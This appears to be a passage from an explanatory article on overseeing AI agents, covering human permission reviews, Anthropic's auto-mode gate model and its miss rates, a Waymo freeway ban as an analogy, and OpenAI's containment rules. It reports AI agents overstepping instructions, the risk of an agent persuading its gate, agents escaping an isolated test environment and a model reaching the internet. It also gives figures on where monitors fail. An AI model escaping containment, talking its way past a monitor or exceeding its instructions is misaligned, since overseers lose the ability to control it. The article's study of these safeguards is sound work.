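With a reviewer who catches 5%, escalating isn't worthwhile even when the agent is certain to fail, because the $5 review has only a one-in-20 chance of saving $50. A careless click costs much less than $5. At 10 cents a click, the reviewer who catches 13.6% would be worth consulting whenever the agent's chance of success was below about 98.5%. That may be a fair price, but the reviewer would still let through 86% of the dangerous commands, however much damage they could do.

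Overcautious self-assessment can also weaken the human review it relies on. An agent that can't reliably tell good actions from bad ones has to escalate many good actions to catch a few bad ones, and each needless request may make the reviewer less likely to notice the next bad one.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work and 3% of its permission requests. These rates aren't directly comparable, because rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision. Still, a plan gives people something to have an opinion about, and they see only one per task, compared with dozens of permission requests.

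### A model as the gate

Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, sends risky actions to a separate model that can block them before they run. In the test with the planted commands, it blocked 89.0% of the 1,053 commands and missed 116. Human reviewers caught only six of those 116, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

The gate reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent could not persuade it to approve a bad action, a danger that also appeared in the simulated trading tests. In the earlier post's tests, the gate blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the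 gate had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it has to escalate to a person. Outside software keeps the count, so escalation doesn't depend on the agent noticing that anything is wrong. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, uses a similar gate that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. About 7% of conversations include at least one interruption of the user.

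Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

A gate that misses some dangerous commands makes harm less frequent but doesn't limit how severe it can be. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It has also added a category of actions that the gate should never approve, including sending secrets to outside services. Users can still switch the gate off, and before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped permission checks altogether.

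### Waymo's freeway restriction

A California regulator recently banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways because of their record, though these cars aren't language-model agents. On 5 November 2026, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on another freeway.

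California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

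The main problem was construction zones, but the restriction covers every freeway. A map shows in advance which roads are freeways, while a work zone can appear overnight, so the broader rule is much easier to enforce. It also blocks many trips that would have gone well, just as the refund cap blocks an easy refund on an expensive television. Relying on the cars to recognize the closures would have blocked fewer trips, but they had repeatedly failed to do that. And because the cars share software, many of them are likely to make the same mistake.

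Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The suspension was the second such halt in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company had therefore already widened the cars' operating limits once after a safety problem, and the cars then had problems again.

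Waymo may take a long time to earn back permission to drive on California freeways. The restriction applies to its permit for driverless testing as well as its permit for carrying passengers, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The company can't build a new record of driverless freeway trips in the state, so its evidence will have to come from elsewhere, such as closed courses or simulation. An operator who removes all of an AI agent's authority has the same problem. If the agent could still propose actions for a person to carry out, the operator would at least have new results to judge.

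California also has a more precise limit. Under rules the DMV adopted in April, emergency officials can electronically ask a company to have its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such a request affects far fewer trips than a ban on all freeways, but an official has to know about the hazard and send the request in time.

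### Containment at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had set up to isolate them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the escape to the company's decision to pause some of its training. The environment was supposed to be a hard limit, but such limits depend on how well they are enforced. For example, a $500 cap is guaranteed to hold only if the agent has no way to reach the money except through the gate that enforces it.

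OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November it published its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rules set different safeguards for different stages, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

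| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet and company code | The model's own training, automatic checks and monitoring |
| Public release | Wide use by individuals and organizations | The model's own training, automatic checks and later investigations |

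A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI isolates models during research because it can't yet rely on their training alone to prevent harm. Like the refund agent on its ladder of authority, the model gains access as evidence about its behavior accumulates. The second step is large because a mistake there can directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models.

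The September incident shows why the speed of a response matters. Monitoring software detected the model's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours. Under the new rules, the software automatically stops a job when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI has also built a central switch, which it describes in *Control Room*. The switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, so if most of September's delay was spent deciding what to do, the automatic stop is the more important change.

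The switch acts on the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the switch breaks, the models stop producing output, which engineers call *failing closed*. The trading fleet *failed open* when its positions went ahead without their stops. Failing closed interrupts good work whenever the safeguard breaks, but this gives operators a strong reason to repair it quickly.

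OpenAI also has its strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolated environment. A barrier that held last year's model may not hold this year's, so one successful test isn't enough. Even repeated tests can show only that these models didn't find a way out with the time and tools they had.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal the company is still working towards. For now, OpenAI writes and enforces these containment rules itself, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company controls the rules and the model does not, much as a bank sets limits on its own traders. Waymo, by contrast, needs the state's permission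 to return to California's freeways.
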